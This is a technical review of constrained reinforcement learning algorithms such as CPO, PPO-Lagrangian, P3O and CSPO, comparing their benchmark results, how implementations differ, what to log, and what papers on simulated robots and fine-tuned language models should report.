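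### Why CPO went over the limit

CPO uses a linear approximation in the policy's parameters to predict how an update will change the cost. Zhang and colleagues, who developed P3O, suggest that this approximation's error may explain CPO's constraint violations.

Curvature alone would not keep the cost above the limit. In the running example, let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and start at p = 0.20. The linear prediction allows θ to rise by 0.3125, which should bring p to 0.25 but brings it to 0.255. The next update starts from the measured cost of 0.255 and corrects the error.

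An error that recurs at every update is more harmful. Suppose each update adds 0.05 more cost than CPO predicts, perhaps because the cost critic doesn't capture some consequences of seeking reward. If p starts at 0.25, an update meant to leave the cost unchanged raises it to 0.30. The next update is meant to reduce the cost by 0.05, but the error cancels the reduction. The cost then stays at 0.30 because CPO does not accumulate past violations. A learned multiplier would keep rising until the measured cost came down.

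One way to test this explanation is to compare CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian, which also takes trust-region steps but has a learned multiplier. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports runs of both methods in several programs, and the table averages the results on four navigation tasks. Each entry gives the return as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's, then the cost as a multiple of the limit of 25.

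| Algorithm | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | Another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.28, 0.92 | 0.34, 0.73 | – |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.44, 1.09 | 0.40, 0.92 | 0.26, 0.78 |
| CPO | 0.44, 1.52 | 0.70, 2.79 | 0.18, 2.46 |
| FOCOPS | 0.34, 1.25 | – | 0.71, 3.44 |

In Safety Starter Agents, TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit on average, while CPO's cost was nearly three times the limit. Both methods use a trust-region step, so that step alone doesn't explain CPO's failure. A plausible cause is that CPO lacks feedback from past violations. The gap between the two methods is much smaller in SafePO, so the size of CPO's violation also depends on the implementation.

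### The same algorithm in different programs

The last row of the table shows an even larger effect of code. FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space) solves for an improved policy within the constraints and then fits the network to it. Its original implementation had about twice the return of SafePO's version and nearly three times the cost. A comparison with FOCOPS could therefore show a new method to be safer or less safe, depending on which version was used.

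Some differences between implementations are unrelated to how they handle cost. On a task where a humanoid robot must run below a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.72 in SafePO and 0.07 in Safety Starter Agents. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both had returns above 0.7 in SafePO and 0.05 in Safety Starter Agents. The three methods treat cost differently but all had low returns in Safety Starter Agents, so the likely cause is in the code they share.

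Ji and colleagues score each program by dividing its average return by its average cost. PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64 in SafePO and 0.41 in Safety Starter Agents. The ratio suits problems where lower cost is always better, but in a constrained problem, reducing cost below the limit has no benefit. An agent with a return of 0.1 and a cost of 0.1 would score 1, higher than both implementations.

Their main experiment covers more tasks, all in SafePO. Averaging its 20 navigation tasks gives the following results.

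| Algorithm | Return | Cost as a multiple of the limit | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.36 | 0.84 | 14 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 0.30 | 1.20 | 9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.64 | 1.23 | 8 |
| CPO | 0.67 | 1.32 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 0.35 | 1.66 | 7 |

PPO-Lagrangian is again safer than CPO but gets less reward. TRPO-Lagrangian nearly matches CPO on both measures, so most of the difference between PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in this program could come from replacing PPO with a trust-region learner rather than from how each method handles the constraint.

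The averages also depend on how well the unconstrained baseline learned. On a task where a point robot pushes a box, CPO's return was 2.22 times that of unconstrained PPO, and RCPO's was 5.30 times. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable return, so PPO must have learned the task badly. Leaving out this task lowers CPO's average return from 0.67 to 0.59.

All five methods in the table perform similarly on the six tasks with a speed limit, with average returns between 0.54 and 0.61. On these tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98 per cent and the return by 45 per cent compared with PPO. Ji and colleagues attribute the larger differences on the navigation tasks to the randomness of those tasks.

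### P3O's mixed record

P3O puts a hinge penalty on PPO's cost surrogate. Zhang and colleagues used five seeds to compare it with three other methods on the circling task AntCircle and on PointGather, where a point robot collects apples and avoids bombs.

| Algorithm | AntCircle return | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather return | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.92 | 46.18 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
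| FOCOPS | 232.08 | 34.50 | 3.14 | 0.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.82 | 27.71 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| CPO | 214.45 | 57.66 | 3.11 | 0.73 |

P3O had the highest return on both tasks and kept its cost close to the limit. Its advantage over FOCOPS is clearer on PointGather, where the 95 per cent intervals for return do not overlap, than on AntCircle, where they do.

PPO-Lagrangian used only 55 per cent of its cost allowance on AntCircle. In the running example, an agent that did the same would choose fast with probability 0.14 and earn about 0.655 instead of 0.70. P3O's lead may therefore be partly due to PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier being too high, which better settings might have fixed. Zhang and colleagues warn that PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate.

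P3O and FOCOPS were both implemented in Safety Starter Agents with the same training tricks to reduce differences in code, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separate programs. P3O still differs from PPO-Lagrangian in its penalty, its clip and its lack of a learned multiplier, so its gain over PPO-Lagrangian cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

OmniSafe reports nearly the opposite ranking. After 10 million training steps with a cost limit of 25, P3O had a lower return than PPO-Lagrangian on 13 of 14 tasks. P3O exceeded the cost limit on ten tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on six. The next table compares the two methods across studies. Each entry gives return, then cost.

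| Source and task | Cost limit | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, AntCircle | 50 | 189.82, 27.71 | 253.92, 46.18 |
| OmniSafe, PointGoal1 | 25 | 12.96, 25.80 | 1.60, 31.10 |
| OmniSafe, CarGoal1 | 25 | 13.27, 21.72 | −1.10, 50.58 |
| OmniSafe, Ant with a speed limit | 25 | 3,262, 12.05 | 2,637, 20.69 |
| OmniSafe, Hopper with a speed limit | 25 | 962, 13.96 | 1,232, 16.33 |
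| *CSPO*, Hopper with a speed limit | 25 | 607, 22.59 | 1,255, 24.4 |

P3O achieves a higher return in both Hopper results. The contradiction is mainly in navigation, where OmniSafe's P3O agents achieved almost no return and still exceeded the cost limit. Excessive caution would explain the low return but not the violation.

The cost on PointGoal1 has a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 80. These figures would result if one episode in eight had a cost of nearly 240 and the rest had none. An agent that usually stands still but occasionally stays in a hazard for a long time would produce this pattern.

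A penalty that outweighs the reward could produce such an agent. This could happen if, for instance, OmniSafe's code omits the factor 1 − γ from the hinge's offset, but the scores alone cannot establish this. The tasks also differ, so a correct implementation might still do worse on PointGoal1 than on AntCircle. However, Zhang and colleagues tested P3O on Safety Gym's PointGoal and reported no such collapse.

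### One library, two sets of results

*CSPO* also ran its baselines in OmniSafe, with the same limit and number of training steps, but its results for PPO-Lagrangian differ greatly from the library's own.

| Task | OmniSafe: return, cost | *CSPO*: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 12.96, 25.80 | 21.78, 22.0 |
| CarGoal | 13.27, 21.72 | 27.70, 26.8 |
| Ant | 3,262, 12.05 | 3,134, 24.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,946, 3.44 | 1,841, 24.6 |
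| Humanoid | 6,624, 5.87 | 6,415, 25.49 |

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from how the results were measured. OmniSafe evaluated agents after training and reported means. *CSPO* averages the last 100 epochs of training and uses the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. A few failed runs would lower OmniSafe's mean but might not affect the interquartile mean. OmniSafe's standard deviation on CarGoal is 9.26, large enough to suggest that some runs did fail.

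The costs show a more regular pattern. On all five speed-limited robots that both sources cover, OmniSafe reports lower costs than *CSPO* does for both PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version. A learned multiplier pulls the training policy's cost towards the limit, so costs logged during training should be near 25. The trained agents may have behaved more cautiously in OmniSafe's separate evaluation.

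One possible reason is that an evaluation program can pick the policy's most likely action instead of sampling. In the running example, the correct policy chooses fast with probability 0.25, so a program that picks the most likely action would always choose slow and record no cost. Anyone comparing the two tables should check this setting and the versions of the library and the environments.

The benchmark version also matters for older results. Ji and colleagues adjusted the point and car robots in Safety-Gymnasium to reduce their oscillations, so a PointGoal score from 2019 comes from a slightly different robot.

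### CSPO's lead and its violations during training

*CSPO* compares its method, which scales a quadratic penalty by the constraint's slope, with 11 others on nine tasks, using five seeds. On PointGoal, CSPO had a return of 23.79 at a cost of 23.7. APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method, was close behind with a return of 23.12 at a cost of 24.3. On Hopper, CSPO had a return of 1,692, compared with 607 for PPO-Lagrangian.

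On HalfCheetah, CSPO's return was 2,008, lower than FOCOPS (2,871) and the PID method (2,798), which both stayed within the limit. The paper's claim that CSPO consistently achieves the best locomotion returns is therefore too strong. On CarButton, CSPO had the highest return of any method within the limit, but it was only 0.70. Unconstrained PPO reached about 17.5 in OmniSafe's tests, so the best safe agent had learned very little of the task.

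*CSPO* is more useful for its record of violations during training, which counts the epochs in which the average cost exceeded the limit and the epochs each recovery took.

| Task and method | Final cost | Epochs over the limit | Epochs to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, CSPO | 23.7 | 66 | 3.1 |
| PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian | 22.0 | 112 | 7.1 |
| PointGoal, APPO | 24.3 | 116 | 4.1 |
| Ant, CSPO | 24.5 | 123 | 5.2 |
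| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 24.3 | 122 | 14.0 |
| Ant, APPO | 24.5 | 139 | 4.6 |

All six final costs are within the limit, yet every method spent many epochs above it. On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian violated the limit equally often, but CSPO recovered almost three times as fast. A table of final costs would not show how often each method violated the limit or how quickly it recovered. Violations during training may not matter for a robot that learns in simulation, but each one could cause damage if the robot learns on real hardware.

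CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, and APPO did on eight. Both methods add a quadratic penalty to a multiplier, so these results are fairly good evidence that such a penalty speeds recovery. They are weaker evidence for CSPO's scaling, because APPO recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah.

*CSPO* argues that its comparisons with PPO-Lagrangian and APPO isolate the benefit of the scaled correction, because its loss reduces to PPO-Lagrangian's when α = 0 and resembles APPO's when w = 1. But even with α = 0, CSPO differs from OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian, which clips a mixed advantage once and divides by 1 + λ. CSPO clips reward and cost separately and does not divide. Its printed loss also divides the cost surrogate, but not the reward surrogate, by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a given λ therefore gives cost 100 times as much weight relative to reward as it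 does in the mixed advantage. Isolating the correction would require running CSPO's own code with α = 0.

Tuning may also have favoured CSPO, which used different values of α for navigation and locomotion, while P3O and APPO each used one penalty factor for all tasks. In a separate test, CSPO was less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. This suggests that CSPO may need less tuning, but also that PPO-Lagrangian had more to gain from tuning in the main comparison.

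### PPO-EAL on four simulated robots

Ding and colleagues used a different simulator and limited how often each robot could exceed physical thresholds. Their tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a double pendulum, reaching with a robot arm, and walking on four legs. They tested PPO-EAL, which adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, both with and without a derivative term in the multiplier update. The table gives average rewards over the last 100 iterations. An asterisk means the method exceeded at least one limit, on average over those iterations or at the end of training.

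| Method | Cart-pole | Double pendulum | Robot arm | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 596.4* | 577.3* | 18.5* | 27.2* |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 597.4 | 575.3* | 18.7 | 27.1 |
| P3O | 595.1* | 563.4 | 33.3 | 25.7* |
| APPO | 596.4* | 565.8 | 33.8 | 26.9* |
| PPO-EAL | 597.2 | 576.3 | 35.4* | 27.5 |
| PPO-EAL with derivative term | 597.7 | 577.3 | 33.7 | 27.6 |

Only the version with the derivative term has no asterisk marking a violation. But several of the violations are tiny, and Ding and colleagues treat some of them as noise. The rewards on cart-pole differ by less than 0.5 per cent, so that task is weak evidence of which method is best.

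The robot arm produced the largest differences, but they are hard to interpret. Unconstrained PPO earned only 18.5, about half as much as most of the constrained methods. It cannot have found the best unconstrained policy, because every policy available to the constrained methods was also available to it. PPO-Lagrangian's score was similar, and this may be because it also failed to learn the task, not because it traded off reward and cost poorly.

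P3O stayed much further below its limits here than on AntCircle. The walking robot trained with P3O exceeded the joint-position threshold 0.17 per cent of the time, under a limit of 1 per cent, and earned the lowest reward of any method. The arm trained with P3O violated both velocity thresholds less than a tenth as often as the limits allowed. Ding and colleagues used a variant of P3O with normalised costs, so the difference from AntCircle could come from the normalisation, from κ or from the tasks.

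The comparison on the walking robot uses the only one of five seeds with which PPO-EAL met every limit. Averaged over all five, its velocity and torque violations exceeded their limits. With the derivative term, the averages met all three limits, but only two of the five runs met all three. Ding and colleagues report no five-seed test for the baselines. PPO-Lagrangian also met every limit in its single run, but that run could have been better or worse than typical.

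Ding and colleagues also tried six combinations of limits on the walking robot without retuning. By their own assessment, PPO-EAL without the derivative term met every limit in only one combination, the one from the main comparison. The version with the derivative term succeeded in three and narrowly missed in a fourth. PPO-EAL's settings seem to suit the limits they chose for the main comparison, and they did not test whether the same is true of the baselines.

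The last experiment used a real robot arm to fit a gear onto a shaft. In 20 trials each, PPO-EAL succeeded 80 per cent of the time and unconstrained PPO 30 per cent. In successful trials, the peak contact force averaged 53.4 newtons with unconstrained PPO, 28.7 with PPO-EAL, and 21.5 with PPO-EAL and the derivative term. All three averages exceed the 15-newton threshold used in training, but the constraint limited how often the force exceeded that threshold, not how high it peaked. The results support training with a constraint, but the experiment included no other constrained method, so it doesn't show which penalty to choose.

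### No isolated test of where the penalty enters

None of these comparisons changes only where the cost is subtracted while keeping the learner, critics, clipping and multiplier rule fixed. They cannot show whether penalising the reward, the advantage or the policy loss works best for robot control.

OmniSafe's results for RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian isolate the effect of where the penalty is applied only if the two implementations differ in nothing else, which would have to be checked in the code. On CarGoal1, RCPO had a return of 18.71 and a cost of 23.10, compared with 27.04 and 26.80 for TRPO-Lagrangian. RCPO in its original form penalises the reward, but a library's version can mix advantages instead, and its policy step can differ from TRPO's.

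Random variation would be a problem even then. PPO-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal1 in OmniSafe has a standard deviation of 6.95. If seeds vary by that much, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 4.4 with five seeds each and about 5.7 with three. FOCOPS's lead of 2 over PPO-Lagrangian on that task is less than half of either standard error. Changing where the penalty enters could easily have an effect of that size, and detecting it would take many more runs. About 50 seeds per method would bring the standard error down to 1.4.

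The closest controlled evidence comes from outside robot control. Girgis and colleagues' Constrained GRPO experiments varied only whether reward and cost were standardised before or after being combined.

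## Criteria for choosing an implementation

No implementation is clearly best on benchmark scores, so the choice has to start from the task. In the table below, "experiment" means that a comparison supports the choice, though usually a comparison of whole algorithms. "Derivation" means that the choice follows from the mathematics or the running example, and "practice" means that programmers commonly make it without a test that isolates its effect. Most tasks match several rows, and the choices can be combined.

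| Property of the task | Implementation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost has a known price | Fixed weight in the reward, one critic | Derivation |
| Average cost has a limit | Learned multiplier, or a hinge with κ above the correct multiplier | Derivation |
| Any violation during training does damage | Override unsafe actions, with a penalty only as an addition | Experiment |
| Violations during training should be brief | Multiplier plus a quadratic penalty or proportional term | Experiment |
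| Initial policy is over the limit | Multiplier or hinge; a logarithmic barrier only with temporary limits | Derivation |
| A few constraints | One multiplier for each | Practice |
| Ten or more constraints | One cost critic with an output for each | Practice |
| A second critic is affordable | Mixed advantage, clipped once | Derivation for the critics, practice for the clip |
| Only one critic is affordable | Penalised reward with a slow multiplier | Derivation |
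| No critic, similar exchange rates across prompts | Standardise each signal within its group, then combine | Experiment |
| No critic, very different exchange rates | Centre within groups, without dividing by each group's standard deviation | Derivation |
| Cost is rare | A denser cost signal | Experiment |
| Cost estimate is noisy | More episodes per estimate, or a smaller step size for λ | Derivation |
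| Little time for tuning | Standard multiplier update, with settings from a similar task | Experiment |

The last row is based on the study by Spoor and colleagues, in which the standard update met the limit most often. PID control has more settings to tune and is worth the effort mainly when the cost oscillates.

### When violations during training matter

Most robot controllers learn in simulation, where a collision does no damage. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, give this as their reason for ignoring safe exploration when they trained walking controllers for seven different legged robots. A penalty is not enough on real hardware, because the agent has to violate the constraint before it can learn not to.

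*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) compares penalties with overrides on a simulated arm that reaches for a target among obstacles. A model checked each proposed action, and staying still was always safe. Replacing every unsafe action with no movement prevented all violations. The penalty method, PPO-Lagrangian, had fewer violations than ordinary PPO but did not eliminate them. The override slowed early learning, presumably because it replaced most actions. Adding a network trained beforehand to propose feasible actions solved this and gave the highest return of any method without a single violation.

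This approach needs a model of which actions are safe and a safe action to fall back on. The same paper's second task, planning a path for an aircraft that cannot stop, had neither a perfect model nor a fallback. On that task, a Lagrangian version of an off-policy algorithm reduced violations slightly but never learned to reach the targets.

A penalty can also lose its effect late in training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared an override with a Lagrangian penalty, again using an off-policy learner. On a pendulum task, the penalised agent's best saved model violated the constraint 7.95 per cent of the time, but its final model did so 43.49 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 48.55. With a spread that large, some runs must have violated the constraint almost constantly and others hardly at all.

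### One constraint or many

Practitioners disagree about using Lagrangian methods with several constraints. OmniSafe's guide lists "highly scalable" among the methods' advantages, but its list of problems includes difficulty with multiple costs, overshoot, and the need for different settings on different tasks. Kim and colleagues, who had more than ten constraints, describe Lagrangian methods as sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and often unstable, and built on IPO's logarithmic barrier instead.

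Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, instead chose PPO-Lagrangian for a small humanoid robot with limits on energy use and on departures from a reference motion. They compared it with IPO, P3O and a method that alternates between raising reward and reducing a violated cost. The robot used the least energy with PPO-Lagrangian, which also converged quickly and stably. The number of constraints may explain why the two papers disagree, but the robots and programs also differed, and neither paper shows which method would work on the other's task.

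Kim and colleagues made two changes that are useful with any barrier. They use a single cost critic network with several outputs, which saves memory and computation. They also set temporary limits based on the current policy's cost, so training can start with a policy that exceeds the real limit. In the running example, an agent that always chooses fast has a cost of 1, so the barrier for a limit of 0.25 is undefined. With a temporary limit of 1.1 and t = 10, the best p is 0.85. A new limit of 0.95 then lowers it to 0.70, and the process repeats.

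An implementation can avoid multipliers by multiplying the reward by a score that drops to zero after any violation. In one driving experiment that used this reward, GRPO scored 0.612 on real scenes and PPO 0.589, both below the 0.651 of the supervised model they started from. Girgis and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suggest that the reward gives no useful signal when a single violation reduces it to zero.

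Sometimes the limit should hold in each kind of situation, not just on average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single multiplier cannot guarantee this, since low costs in some states can offset high costs in others. A network can learn a separate λ for each state, but according to the paper, this amplifies the oscillations of Lagrangian training. If the situations fall into a few known classes, giving each class its own multiplier is simpler. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this for language agents with different spending budgets, raising the multiplier for a budget when agents with that budget overspend too often.

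### Disagreements about scaling and smoothing

Programmers often train language models without a critic. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives the usual reasons: a critic takes memory and complicates the program, and the reward arrives only at the end of a response. Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation is an open question. Girgis and colleagues divide each signal by its own standard deviation. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* only subtracts the group mean, because the division changes the gradient of the Lagrangian.

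Standardising reward and cost separately within each group removes differences between prompts in the exchange rate, as the earlier example with two starting states showed. Centring alone keeps these differences, but λ then depends on the units of reward and cost again.

Implementations also differ in whether they smooth the cost estimate used to update λ. The budget paper uses only the latest batch, so that the estimate describes the current policy. *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages over the past few episodes. Either approach can work with the standard update, because a small step size already averages out noise over many iterations. Smoothing matters more when the update includes a proportional or derivative term.

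The number of episodes used for each estimate can matter more than the smoothing. If the limit is a violation rate of 1 per cent, an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, as large as the limit itself. Reducing the error to 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 episodes.

### A simulated robot with one cost limit

Yao and colleagues trained a robot to cross a 12-metre square among 20 simulated pedestrians who do not avoid it. The task has a safety limit, but it is not known how much reward a collision should subtract, so a learned multiplier is the matching option in the table. Violations in simulation are harmless, and an untrained robot will probably exceed the limit, which rules out a plain barrier. With one constraint and small networks, the extra computation for a second critic is acceptable. The resulting choice is a mixed advantage with a single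 clip.

The researchers used this with the usual division by 1 + λ, which they say stabilises training and helps convergence. They say they chose a Lagrangian method because it is relatively easy to implement, works with almost any learning algorithm, and has beaten some more complex methods in benchmarks.

The remaining decision is what to count as cost. A collision happens at most once per episode, at the end, so counting only collisions gives the cost critic very few examples to learn from. Yao and colleagues instead limited how far the robot intrudes into a buffer zone around each person's current and predicted positions, which can produce a cost at many steps. The table gives averages over three training runs.

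| Treatment of safety | Success | Collisions | Navigation time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for intrusions | 94.08% | 5.92% | 13.35 |
| Fixed penalty for intrusions | 94.91% | 5.09% | 13.47 |
| Limit on the collision rate | 93.79% | 5.71% | 19.94 |
| Limit on intrusions | 96.93% | 2.93% | 17.54 |

The robot hardly became safer and missed its 3 per cent limit when the cost was the collision rate, but it had about half as many collisions when the cost was intrusions. This is good evidence for using a denser cost but weaker evidence for choosing a learned multiplier over a fixed penalty, because the researchers tried only one fixed weight and a heavier one might also have reduced collisions. The robot with a limit on intrusions took 30 per cent longer to reach its goal than the robot with the fixed penalty.

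With a denser cost, the multiplier holds intrusions rather than collisions at their limit, so the engineer has to measure the collision rate separately and tighten the intrusion limit if collisions are still too frequent. If the robot continues learning on real hardware, it also needs an override.

### A language model with three constraints and no critic

*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer spatial questions about images. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy from 57.7 to 65.1 per cent over 1,000 steps, but the share of answers that contradicted the model's own reasoning rose from 7.4 to 26.1 per cent. The researchers therefore set minimum average scores of 0.95 for consistency between reasoning and answer, 0.95 for the accuracy of visual claims, and 0.7 for the placement of boxes around objects.

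The table suggests one multiplier per constraint. Without a critic, and with no reason to accept much more inconsistency on some questions than on others, it also suggests standardising each signal within its group. Kancheti and colleagues do both, and form

Â = Â_task + λ_1Â_1 + λ_2Â_2 + λ_3Â_3.

The signs are positive because higher scores are better. The result is then standardised again, which can make a learned λ act as if it were simply on or off. Dividing by 1 + λ_1 + λ_2 + λ_3 instead limits the size of the update without this effect.

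Two details of their program are worth copying. It scores consistency only on correct answers, because the model could otherwise meet the constraint by giving wrong answers that follow from wrong reasoning. It also leaves a constraint's multiplier unchanged if fewer than eight outputs in the batch count towards that constraint.

| Training method | Accuracy | Contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
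| GRPO without constraints | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Constraint scores added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Constraint scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate standardisation, every λ fixed at 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate standardisation, learned λ | 67.2% | 1.7% |

The model contradicted itself slightly less often with fixed multipliers than with learned ones, but learning them raised accuracy by 0.84 points. A programmer with little time could therefore start with every λ at 1. The learned multipliers also moved slowly. At the paper's rate of 0.05, λ takes 1,000 updates to rise by 1 when the shortfall is 0.02, and 100 updates when it is 0.2. The second and third rows left out the score for visual claims, so the table does not isolate the effect of standardising separately.

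Separate standardisation loses the signal when all outputs for a prompt get the same score, because subtracting the group's mean leaves zero. Kancheti and colleagues, who used groups of five, argue that it preserves the signal. If 95 per cent of outputs are consistent, about 77 per cent of groups of five contain only consistent outputs and provide no gradient for the consistency constraint. With groups of 16, the figure is 44 per cent.

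### What to log

A program should record the following at every iteration:

- λ, the average cost and the limit
- the return and the average episode length
- the standard deviations of both advantages, before any standardisation
- each critic's squared error, divided by the variance of the returns it predicts
- the share of samples whose probability ratio is outside the clip interval
- the norms of the reward gradient and the cost gradient

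The reward and cost gradients are best measured on the whole batch before the first policy step, because noise in small minibatches inflates their norms. Once training has settled with the cost at its limit, the norm of the reward gradient should be about λ times the norm of the cost gradient. This comparison is valid only if both gradients are computed from the signals as scaled in the penalised objective, where λ is applied.

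| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| λ rises, cost does not fall, cost gradient is near zero | Sampled outputs hardly differ in cost | Use larger groups or more exploration |
| λ rises, cost does not fall, cost gradient is large | Unattainable limit, sign error or poor cost critic | Train on cost alone |
| Cost settles far below the limit, λ is above zero | λ is falling too slowly, or the program standardises the mixture | Start λ lower or raise its step size; check the order |
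| Cost settles far below the limit, λ is zero | The limit does not bind, or the agent has not learned the task | Compare the return with unconstrained training |
| λ stays at zero, cost is over the limit | Discounted cost compared with a limit on the total | Check the units |
| λ peaks as cost falls through the limit | Oscillation from integral control | Add a proportional term |
| Standard deviation of cost advantages nears zero | Violations have become rare, and standardisation amplifies noise | Set a minimum for the divisor |
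| A single critic's error jumps when λ changes | The critic lags behind λ | Slow λ down or add a cost critic |
| Cost critic's relative error stays near 1 | It predicts no better than a constant | Use a denser cost |
| Many ratios are outside the clip interval | The policy moves too far on each batch | Take fewer or smaller steps |
| λ times the cost gradient stays far longer than the reward gradient | Cost dominates the update | Check whether λ is too high |
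| Cost falls as episodes get shorter | The agent is ending episodes early | Track cost per step and task success |

Training on cost alone means setting the reward to zero for a short run. If the cost still stays above the limit, raising λ will not help. Suppose the slow action in the running example had a cost of 0.3 instead of 0. Even an agent that always chose slow would exceed the limit of 0.25, and λ would rise by 0.05η in every round of training. If the cost does fall, the fault is probably in how the program combines reward and cost, as in the driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues when standardisation came last.

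Logging λ can also change how a comparison should be interpreted. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a final λ of 0.00 for PPO-Lagrangian on a navigation task. PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 23.23 and hit walls in 6.0 per cent of cases, compared with 17.95 and 3.7 per cent for PPO. If λ was exactly zero, the last updates were ordinary PPO updates, so an active penalty at the end of training cannot explain the difference. The difference may have come from earlier values of λ, other differences between the programs or chance, since each method had only three runs.

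An implementation should log episode length because the average cost can hide a failure. In the cart-pole task of *Learning When to Act*, many of the final agent's episodes ended early, but the constraint signal did not show this.

### What a paper has to report

Relying on an algorithm's name or a printed formula can lead to implementing the wrong penalty. *Arm-Constrained Curriculum Learning for Loco-Manipulation of the Wheel-Legged Robot* (2024) calls its method P3O but prints a logarithmic barrier, which is IPO's penalty, instead of P3O's hinge. Huang and colleagues print IPO's barrier as the logarithm of the cost minus the limit, which is undefined whenever the cost is below the limit.

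A paper should therefore report:

- the policy loss as the program computes it, with its signs, clips and divisors, and the order of standardising and combining
- the definition and units of the cost, and whether the limit applies to a discounted sum, an episode's total or an average per step
- the discount and decay parameters for reward and cost, the critics' learning rates and any layers they share
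- the initial value, step size, optimiser and cap of λ, or the value of κ
- the number of episodes behind each cost estimate, any smoothing, and whether λ changes before or after the policy
- the versions of the library and the environment
- the final cost and λ of every run, and how many iterations were over the limit
- how many settings the researchers tried for each method, including the baselines
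- whether the evaluation sampled actions or removed the randomness, as Yao and colleagues did
- whether the results come from the final model or the best saved one

On the pendulum task in *Learning When to Act*, the last item alone changes the reported violation rate from 7.95 to 43.49 per cent.
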